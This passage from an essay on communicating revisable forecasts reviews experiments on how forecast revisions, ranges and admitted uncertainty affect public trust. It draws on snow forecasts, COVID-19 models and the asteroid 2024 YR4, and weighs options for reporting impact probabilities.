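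The 2017 forecasts also show how little a forecast may improve in one day. In the set the students saw, the first forecast missed by 2.42 inches on average and the second by 2.14, although the reversed pairs may understate the improvement. A forecaster with one more day of data will rarely be 89% sure that her old figure was wrong and her new one right. The case for updating is stronger over longer gaps. In *Communicating uncertainty in weather forecasts*, Messori, Jewson and Scher (2025) propose telling users how often the later forecast is better. They give the example of heavy-rain forecasts, where the one issued a day ahead is better than the one issued five days ahead nine times out of ten.

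### Disagreement between two forecasters

People often see different forecasts for the same day in different apps. In *The Effects of Consistency among Simultaneous Forecasts on Weather-Related Decisions*, Su, Burgeno and Joslyn (2021) tested the effect of such disagreement using the school-closure task, with snow forecasts from two sources on the day before the storm. Errors lowered trust, but disagreement between the sources did not lower it significantly. Students roughly averaged the two forecasts, expected a wider range of outcomes and made more cautious decisions. Readers can attribute disagreement between two forecasters to difficult weather, but they are more likely to blame a forecaster who contradicts her own earlier figure.

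### Ranges that narrow or widen

Some forecasters publish a range, such as 1.4 to 3.1°C of warming by 2100, and a revision can make it wider or narrower. The conference poster *Trusting an uncertain forecaster* (Løhre, Teigen and Hohle, 2015) describes two experiments on how people react. In the first, participants read an invented climate scientist's reports from 2001 and 2014. They trusted the scientist more if the range had narrowed than if it had widened, and the same range seemed better to them when the earlier one had been wider. They also expected a range that had narrowed to keep narrowing.

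In the second experiment, only one end of the range moved. Participants again took narrowing as a sign that scientists were getting better at predicting the climate, but this time they did not trust the scientist more for it. The evidence that narrowing increases trust therefore comes from only one of the two experiments. Lowering the bottom of the range seemed to reduce trust while raising the top did not, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.061). Løhre and colleagues had predicted this difference, reasoning that a higher upper limit for sea-level rise looks like a warning of greater danger rather than an admission of ignorance.

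Readers have some reason to be suspicious when a forecaster widens her range. If she repeatedly measures something fixed and knows how large her errors usually are, her range will shrink with every measurement, so a wider range would mean she had misjudged her errors or left something out. But that is a reason to doubt the old range, and the new one probably reflects her uncertainty better.

Even a perfect forecaster who gives probabilities will sometimes become less certain, as NOAA did about a record El Niño. If readers trust her less for that, she has an incentive to keep sounding more certain than she is.

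### When politicians criticise the forecast

The students in the snow experiments judged the forecasts for themselves, but in the spring of 2020 Americans saw projections of COVID-19 change while politicians argued about whether to believe them. *Sensational COVID-19 communication erodes confidence in science* (2020), a Cornell University news release, describes five survey experiments on this, in which the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner questioned more than 6,000 American adults that May and June.

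Kreps and Kriner found that reversals in scientific predictions were associated with lower trust in science, according to Dolan (2020), in *Democratic criticism of COVID-19 models — but not Republican criticism — erodes public trust*. Kriner thought such reversals were almost inevitable with a new virus, because early projections were based on so little data.

Trust could also fall when the projections hadn't changed. Participants who read that some Democratic governors had questioned the models' accuracy became less supportive of science. Reading the same thing about Republican governors had little negative effect, and made Democratic participants more supportive. Real quotations produced a similar pattern. After people read New York's Democratic governor, Andrew Cuomo, disparaging the models, support for using them to guide reopening fell by 13%, and support for science in general also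 fell.

Kreps and Kriner attribute this to people's expectations. If a politician would attack the models whether they were good or bad, his attack is no evidence against them. Criticism from someone who usually defends scientists is more surprising and so more informative. The two parties' roles are specific to the United States in mid-2020, and Kriner said the results might have been different a few months later.

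They also tested how confident a message should sound. Alarming messages that played down the uncertainty raised support for using the models by 21%, mostly among people who knew less about science. Messages that acknowledged the uncertainty were less persuasive. Kriner warned that the alarming approach could backfire once new data contradicted it. That is fairly likely, but the survey couldn't test it because it measured opinion right after a single message.

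These results suggest that a public revision can reduce trust in a way the snow experiments did not test. Critics can quote the revision, and readers who would have accepted the new figure may trust the forecaster less because of how others interpret the change.

### From snow days to real warnings

The snow experiments separate the effects of revisions from those of errors more cleanly than any real storm could, but the stakes were low. Students who trusted a bad forecast lost a few points, and they could not switch to another forecaster. A family that left home for a hurricane that turned away has more reason to remember the bad forecast, and can ignore the next warning.

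Participants also saw only one revision for each storm, whereas the impact probability of 2024 YR4 changed many times in two months. Burgeno and Joslyn tested for a gradual loss of trust by having the same named forecaster revise either every forecast or none for six storms in a row. In the first experiment, trust in forecasters who kept revising fell significantly over the six storms in only one case, and the later experiments found no such effect. That is mildly reassuring, but participants saw all six storms in a single sitting.

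The ratings in the snow experiments concerned the quality of the forecasts, but people also care about a forecaster's motives. On 29 January 2020 the World Health Organization suggested that masks would do little to protect the general public from the coronavirus. On 6 April it still said the public didn't need them, despite growing evidence that people without symptoms could spread the virus. Burgeno recounts that it was partly trying to save masks for health workers, and that its simplified message later drew criticism as both inconsistent and inaccurate. Saying that masks worked but hospitals needed them first would have been slightly more complicated and much easier to defend. Anyone who concluded that the organisation had hidden its reasons might also have doubted its honesty, which the experiments' ratings didn't measure.

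There is little evidence from real events. *Media Representations of Science during the First Wave of the COVID-19 Pandemic* analysed news and social media on the island of Ireland, where the policies of three governments sometimes differed. Inconsistent scientific statements caused immediate frustration, but many articles tempered it by explaining that scientific knowledge is always provisional. The analysis covers only what people published, so it can't show how many readers lost trust or for how long.

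Burgeno and Joslyn cite a field study of Hurricane Katrina, which found that conflicting evacuation orders led African American residents to take the storm less seriously and contributed to their failure to evacuate. But conflicting orders leave people unsure which one is in force, while a revised forecast replaces the old one. The students seem to have understood this about forecasts, since their estimates closely followed the newer figure.

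The snow results also apply better to forecasts of amounts than to probabilities. By Wednesday the students could see whether a forecast of 4 inches had been wrong and weigh the forecaster's accuracy against her revisions. Someone following a single impact probability can judge the forecaster only by the revisions. A weather service can answer doubts by publishing its record over thousands of forecasts, but asteroid agencies have had too few serious alerts to do the same.

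## Ways to report a number that will change

An agency without a long record can still tell readers in advance how its estimate may change. Suppose astronomers estimate a 2% chance that a newly discovered asteroid will hit Earth in eight years, and two months of observations will nearly settle the question. As with 2024 YR4, the estimate will climb while Earth stays in the asteroid's projected path and fall to zero if Earth drops out of it.

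If the estimate climbs in small steps, its chance of reaching 5% is 2/5, or 40%, the maximum under the p/a bound. Out of 100 such estimates, about 60 will drop to zero without reaching 5%, 38 will reach 5% and then drop to zero, and two will end in an impact. The astronomers could report this in several ways.

| Report | What readers learn | What they don't learn | How they could misread it |
|---|---|---|---|
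| Number alone: "The chance of an impact is 2%." | How likely an impact is on today's evidence | That the estimate will soon change | Any rise means that the danger is growing and will keep growing |
| Number with its likely course in words: "2%. This may rise before it falls to zero." | That a rise would be no surprise | How likely a rise is, and how large it could be | Astronomers already know that the asteroid will miss |
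| Number with the chances of later values: "2%. There is about a 40% chance that this passes 5%, and it will most likely end near zero." | How far the estimate may move and where it will probably end | What will happen if it doesn't end near zero | The chance of an impact is 40% |
| Range: "1–4%" | That the estimate is imprecise | Whether the range describes disagreement today or possible future estimates | The next estimate will also be between 1% and 4% |
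| Category: "low risk" | Roughly how seriously to take the threat | The probability, and how close it is to the next category | A change of category means a large change in danger |
| Delay: no announcement for two months | Nothing until the matter is nearly settled | That there is any risk | There is no risk |

Reporting the chances of later values gives readers the most information, and they can check those chances against the current estimate, since 40% of 5% is 2%. But the report then contains two percentages about different things, and a hurried headline writer could easily pick the wrong one. Giving counts instead might help, such as "38 out of 100 asteroids like this one will pass 5% and still miss".

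The range "1–4%" might accurately show how much three centres disagree today, but it would be a poor guide to how the estimate will change. A range for the estimate in two months' time would be worse. By then the estimate will be close to zero for 98 asteroids in 100, so a 95% range would include only figures close to zero and leave out the case in which the asteroid hits.

Categories suit officials who need a trigger for action, but a category can change when the estimate barely moves, as 2024 YR4's Torino rating did at 1%. People also interpret verbal categories differently. *Communicating Data Uncertainty* (Galvão and Mitchell, 2022) cites experiments by Budescu and colleagues in which people differed widely in how they understood the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's standard phrases for likelihood. Budescu and colleagues recommended printing a number beside each phrase.

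American intelligence agencies use a second kind of category, attaching a level of confidence to a judgement as well as a probability. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, argue that "confidence" mixes up three questions:

- How reliable is the evidence?
- How much do reasonable people disagree?
- How much would the estimate change with more information?

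The asteroid shows why one confidence label can't cover all three questions. Its 2% could come from hundreds of good measurements, and every centre could agree on it, yet it will almost certainly be out of date in two months. An analyst could reasonably call that either high or low confidence. By contrast, any estimate of the chance of a war between the United States and China by 2030 would be speculative and open to dispute, but a few more months of study would probably not change it much.

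### A precise figure and how far it might move

Gregory Lewis recommends giving a precise estimate together with its resilience, meaning how little it is likely to change with more evidence. In his example, a forecaster puts the chance that the UN will declare a famine in South Sudan this year at 12%, and adds that she expects five more hours of work to move her estimate by 6 points. She could also say she is 95% sure that a group of the best forecasters would settle between 0% and 45%.

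People usually admit uncertainty by rounding the number or replacing it with a phrase such as "pretty unlikely". Lewis objects that this loses information without showing how uncertain the forecaster is. Readers can't tell whether "roughly 10%" allows for 30%. Rounding 12% to 10% also introduces an error of one-sixth into any later calculation that uses the figure.

In the research Lewis cites, sorting forecasts into seven broad bins made even mediocre forecasters measurably less accurate. Rounding to the nearest 10% significantly reduced accuracy only for the best forecasters. Lewis suspects it hurts the others too, but by too little for the studies to detect. He accepts that precision is sometimes a waste of words, such as when someone going into town says they'll be back in about 15 minutes.

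A single figure for resilience works well for the famine, where the estimate could plausibly rise or fall by a similar amount, but badly for the asteroid. Over two months, the asteroid estimate has a 98% chance of falling by 2 points and a 2% chance of rising by 98. The average size of the change is about 4 points (0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 98), but saying "2%, and I expect it to move by 4 points" would mislead readers. For small risks, Lewis's advice therefore makes more sense if the forecaster gives the chances of particular later values.

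Several commenters on his proposal worried about how ordinary listeners would interpret the precise figure. One imagined telling a man in a pub that the chance of famine in Sudan was 12.4%. The man would assume that only an expert could be so exact, and might trust that figure over a vaguer one from somebody who actually knew about Sudan. Another commenter doubted that adding the resilience would fully undo this impression, though he had no evidence either way.

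Lewis replied that listeners will anchor on whatever number they hear, so it might as well be the most accurate one. He suggested softer wording, such as "roughly 12%", and acknowledged that rounding may sometimes communicate better. He cared more about giving some figure for resilience than about making it exact, and thought the effort most worthwhile when the stakes are high.

The objection is a good reason to drop decimal places that add nothing. An agency loses very little by publishing 2% instead of 1.8%. But the objection is a weaker reason to avoid precision altogether, particularly for small risks, because rounding the asteroid's 2% to the nearest 10% would give zero.

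Survey experiments in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) went against the common claim that exact probabilities bias the people who use them. But the participants were national security professionals, who have more practice with such estimates than most people.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Agencies often fear that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a figure for British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature since 1880.

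Everyone in the unemployment group read an official estimate of 1,484,000. Some also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Others read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". These are the average ratings across all three topics, on a seven-point scale:

| | Figure alone | Figure with range | Figure with words |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the figure seemed | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
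| Trust in the figure | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

Across all four experiments, adding a range lowered trust in the figure by only 0.15 standard deviations and had no significant effect on trust in its source. Adding words lowered trust in the figure by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in its source by 0.21. A small fall in trust in the figure is reasonable, because people have learned that it is less exact than it looked.

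In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers answered questions about a live BBC News article on unemployment. Some saw a rate of 3.9% and others saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". The range made the figure seem slightly less certain, but did not lower readers' trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist.

These results are encouraging for agencies that want to publish ranges, but people noticed only that a figure was uncertain, not how uncertain it was. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved the width of the range for some people and doubled it for others, and the change made no significant difference to how uncertain the figure seemed. That is a problem for an agency whose estimate could go from 2% to 20%, because it needs to explain how large the change could be.

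AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* notes that the experiments did not test stated probabilities for beliefs, and that the participants were somewhat more educated than the general public. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a study that was closer to forecasting. In May 2020, the researchers gave 2,309 British adults a figure for daily COVID-19 deaths, either an estimate for the past week (about 555) or a forecast for the coming week (about 591). Some people also saw a range, which was 371 to 1,081 for the forecast. The range did not reduce trust in the figure or its source, but a vague statement of uncertainty reduced trust in the figure.

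However, people who saw the range rated the forecast about as uncertain as people who saw only the figure did (3.94 against 3.99 on a seven-point scale), even though the top of the range was nearly double the central figure. They may have kept their trust partly because the range had so little effect on them. The study therefore supports ranges less strongly than it first appears to.

Other studies have found that ranges can reduce trust. In a larger experiment with 10,519 people in 12 countries, Kerr and colleagues found that a range slightly lowered trust in a COVID-19 statistic, though not in its source. They also cite a study in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists than did people who saw a single number.

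### Preparing people for bad news

None of those participants later saw the figure change, which is when false precision may do the most damage. In the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*, van der Bles warned of a backlash "if people end up feeling misled". *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) tested something close to this with 328 British adults in November 2020, before the effectiveness of COVID-19 vaccines was widely known.

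The participants imagined hearing a government representative announce a new vaccine. In one version, the representative confirmed that it was 60% effective. In the other, she said it was between 50% and 70% effective and explained that the data did not allow a more precise estimate. Everyone then read that, a week later, the most reliable research put the figure nearer to 40%.

Before the bad news, the two groups were equally trusting of the representative and equally willing to have the vaccine. Afterwards, trust and willingness fell in both groups, but they fell about a third of a standard deviation further among people who had heard the confident version. That group ended up with clearly lower trust, but the final difference in willingness was small enough to be due to chance.

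The new figure of 40% was outside the 50–70% range too, so the cautious representative had also been wrong. Admitting uncertainty seems to have protected her even though she had underestimated it. But the confident representative had also said the vaccine would significantly cut infections and allow the government to lift restrictions, while the cautious one only hoped so. Batteux and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of these differences, and people may have been reacting more to a broken promise than to a missing range.

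Another approach is to tell people that uncertainty is normal, much as asteroid experts told reporters that impact probabilities tend to rise and fall. In May and June 2020, Han, Scharnetzki and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty About the COVID-19 Pandemic*, showed 1,497 American adults one of five long messages about the virus. The control message did not mention scientific uncertainty. The second did, and the other three each added one theme to that second message: that such uncertainty was to be expected, that science would make progress, or that people should think of their community.

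People who read about the uncertainty worried more and thought they were more likely to catch the virus than people who read the control message. Among those who also read that uncertainty was to be expected, both ratings were close to the control group's. Han and colleagues concluded that this wording neutralised the bad effects of uncertainty.

That conclusion is too strong. The ratings were not significantly lower than those from people who read about uncertainty without the extra wording, which is the comparison that matters to an agency that has already decided to be open about uncertainty. Han's earlier experiment, about an invented pandemic, found no benefit. Calling uncertainty normal is probably harmless and may help a little, but it doesn't show readers how far a number might move.

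### Telling people that an estimate will move

No published experiment appears to have told members of the public how the probability of an event was likely to change and then measured what they understood or how they reacted to the change. Two studies come close.

In the first, Friedman and Zeckhauser asked 223 military officers and officials at the US National War College to judge three proposals, including a raid to rescue hostages. Some participants read that analysts put the chance that the hostages were in a certain compound at 60%, while others read 75%. Participants also read either that the analysts believed their assessment "could substantially change" with further investigation or that they did not believe this. Separate sentences described how reliable the evidence was and how much the analysts disagreed.

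All three kinds of information influenced the participants' judgements in different ways. In a second experiment, 1,000 online workers with no special training could consistently distinguish the three ideas when making their own political forecasts. People therefore seem able to think about how changeable a probability is separately from how high it is. But "could substantially change" doesn't specify the direction, size or likelihood of the change, and the participants never saw a revised estimate.

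The second study was about economic growth figures, which statisticians revise for years after first publishing them. Galvão and Mitchell showed the latest official figure to more than 3,000 British adults in November 2018 (growth of 1.5%) and to more than 4,000 in August 2020 (a fall of 21.7%). Some saw only the figure. Others also read that it was likely to change, or saw the probable size of later revisions as a range, a shaded strip or a bell curve.

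Past revisions had a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Someone who understood this would have given growth in 2018 only about a 30% chance of really being between 1.2% and 1.8%. Most people already knew that the figure was uncertain, but many badly misjudged how uncertain. The ranges and pictures brought their expectations closer to the record of past revisions than words did, and did not reduce trust in the statistics office. People who knew about the economy and already trusted the office made better use of them.

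In this study, unlike in van der Bles's, people seemed to learn something from the size of a range, possibly because Galvão and Mitchell explained how to read it. Revisions to growth are about equally likely to go up or down, and most are fairly small, so a bell curve describes them well. But a picture of the asteroid's possible estimates in two months would have a tall spike at zero and a tiny one near 100%, and nobody knows whether readers would find that as easy to use.

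Researchers could easily test these formats directly by showing people the asteroid's 2% in each format from the first table, then a rise to 5% a week later. They could then ask participants how likely an impact now seemed, what they expected the next estimate to be and how much they trusted the agency. Some participants would also need to see the estimate rise to 90%, because a reassuring format might fail at that point.

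### "We expect it to drop to zero"

On 6 February 2025, when 2024 YR4 had a 1.8% chance of hitting Earth, ESA told the public that it expected the figure to fall to zero as observations came in. Astronomers have good reasons to say this. The prediction was very likely to be correct, and it was. It also counters the trend effect, because people who know that most such alarms end at zero are less likely to treat a rise from 1% to 2% as the start of a climb to 10%. And it can spare people useless worry when the chance of safety is 98%.

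Telling readers that the estimate will probably fall adds less than it seems to. If the observations will settle the question, a 2% chance of impact already means a 98% chance that the estimate will drop to zero. But readers may count the same good news twice, reasoning that the real risk must be below 2% because experts expect the figure to fall.

A more serious problem is that the reassurance fails for the two asteroids in 100 that hit. At 2%, 5% and 20%, the agency could truthfully say, on the evidence it had, that the estimate would probably drop to zero. People living where the asteroid was going to strike would hear this several times before the agency had to tell them to prepare to leave. These people might reasonably feel that the agency had been wrong every time, just when it most needed them to listen.

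It isn't certain that people would react like this. Batteux and colleagues cite a study in which people learned that a terrorist attack had happened and then saw earlier forecasts of it. Participants judged forecasters who had expressed uncertainty to be more credible and less to blame. A similar study of geological forecasts found no difference. It also isn't clear that hopeful messages calm people. In Han and colleagues' experiment, readers of the message about scientific progress still worried more than the control group, although that message was much vaguer than a forecast that a risk will probably vanish.

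ESA's wording was better on 18 February, when it said that the probability would quickly drop to zero if Earth left the region where the asteroid could be. Readers could see from this that the drop depended on something astronomers did not yet know. But ESA still didn't say that the estimate would keep climbing towards 100% if Earth stayed in the region.

An agency can report both possible outcomes without being alarming. For the asteroid with a 2% chance of impact, it could say: "There is a 98% chance that observations over the next two months will rule out an impact, and a 2% chance that they will show one is coming. Nobody needs to do anything now. If the risk is above 10% in two months, we will publish plans for dealing with it." The first sentence is as calming as "we expect it to drop to zero", and the agency won't have to take it back if the estimate rises.

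The promise to settle the matter in two months must also be realistic. ESA warned in its 6 February post that 2024 YR4 might fade from view before astronomers had enough data to rule out an impact. That warning was as important as the reassurance, because asking people to wait calmly for an answer makes sense only if they are likely to get one.

### Waiting until more is known

An agency could avoid these difficulties by saying nothing until the two months are over. Toshi Hirabayashi, who works on defending Earth from asteroids, wrote in The Conversation that an impact probability without context may not be very useful to the public. He suggested that scientists could avoid adding confusion and fear by waiting for more data or developing new measures of the threat.

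An agency has good reason to wait when nobody could use the information. If it stays silent for two months, it spares the public 98 false alarms out of every 100, and people near the two real impacts still have almost eight years to prepare. A compromise is to announce only asteroids whose estimate reaches a threshold, such as 5%. The public would then hear about 40 of the 100, 38 of which would still miss. International asteroid warnings already work this way, with a threshold of 1%.

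But a reason to wait before acting on a risk is often a reason to publish it without waiting. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million if the asteroid hit. At a 2% chance of impact, it would prevent an average loss of $2 million, so it is worth buying if the buyer must buy it now or never. If she can wait two months to learn whether the asteroid will hit, she will need the precaution only 2% of the time, and its average cost falls to $20,000. Waiting is then better unless the delay would make the precaution only about half as effective. She can work this out only if she knows about the risk and when astronomers expect to settle it.

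Friedman and Zeckhauser describe two American presidents who faced decisions of this kind. In autumn 2010, intelligence officials told Barack Obama that Osama bin Laden might be living in a compound in Pakistan, and he asked them to look for more evidence. By the following spring, the evidence was not much better, and their estimates still ranged from 60% to 95%. Obama ordered the raid because the officials had run out of ways to learn more and every week of delay gave the occupants another chance to leave.

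In 2007 George W. Bush had firmer evidence that Syria was building a nuclear reactor for military use, but he decided not to bomb it. The reactor was years away from producing material for a weapon, and his analysts could keep studying it in the meantime. He had other reasons, including the lack of an imminent threat. Israel destroyed the reactor later that year. In both cases, the president needed to know how high the estimate was and how much it might still change.

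Silence also hinders preparation. Even if the public has nothing to do during the two months, astronomers must book time on large telescopes, and engineers would design a deflection mission. An agency could tell them privately, but the secret would probably not last long among observatories and governments in many countries. When NASA declined to publish a map of where 2024 YR4 might strike, an amateur made one.

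If the news leaks, the agency must explain both the risk and its silence. People may also react badly to having information withheld. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey in which 265 of 763 vaccine-hesitant respondents said that what scientists and politicians told them about COVID-19 had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. About 61% of those 265 felt that key information had been missing, including information about uncertainties and harms. The respondents already had doubts and were explaining their attitudes afterwards, so the survey can't show that fuller information would have persuaded them.

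How long an agency can reasonably wait depends mostly on how much time people need to prepare. A two-month delay barely matters for an impact eight years away. But if a river may flood on Saturday and forecasters won't be sure until Friday night, people who need a day to move their livestock have to be warned before then, even if the chance of a flood is only 2%.
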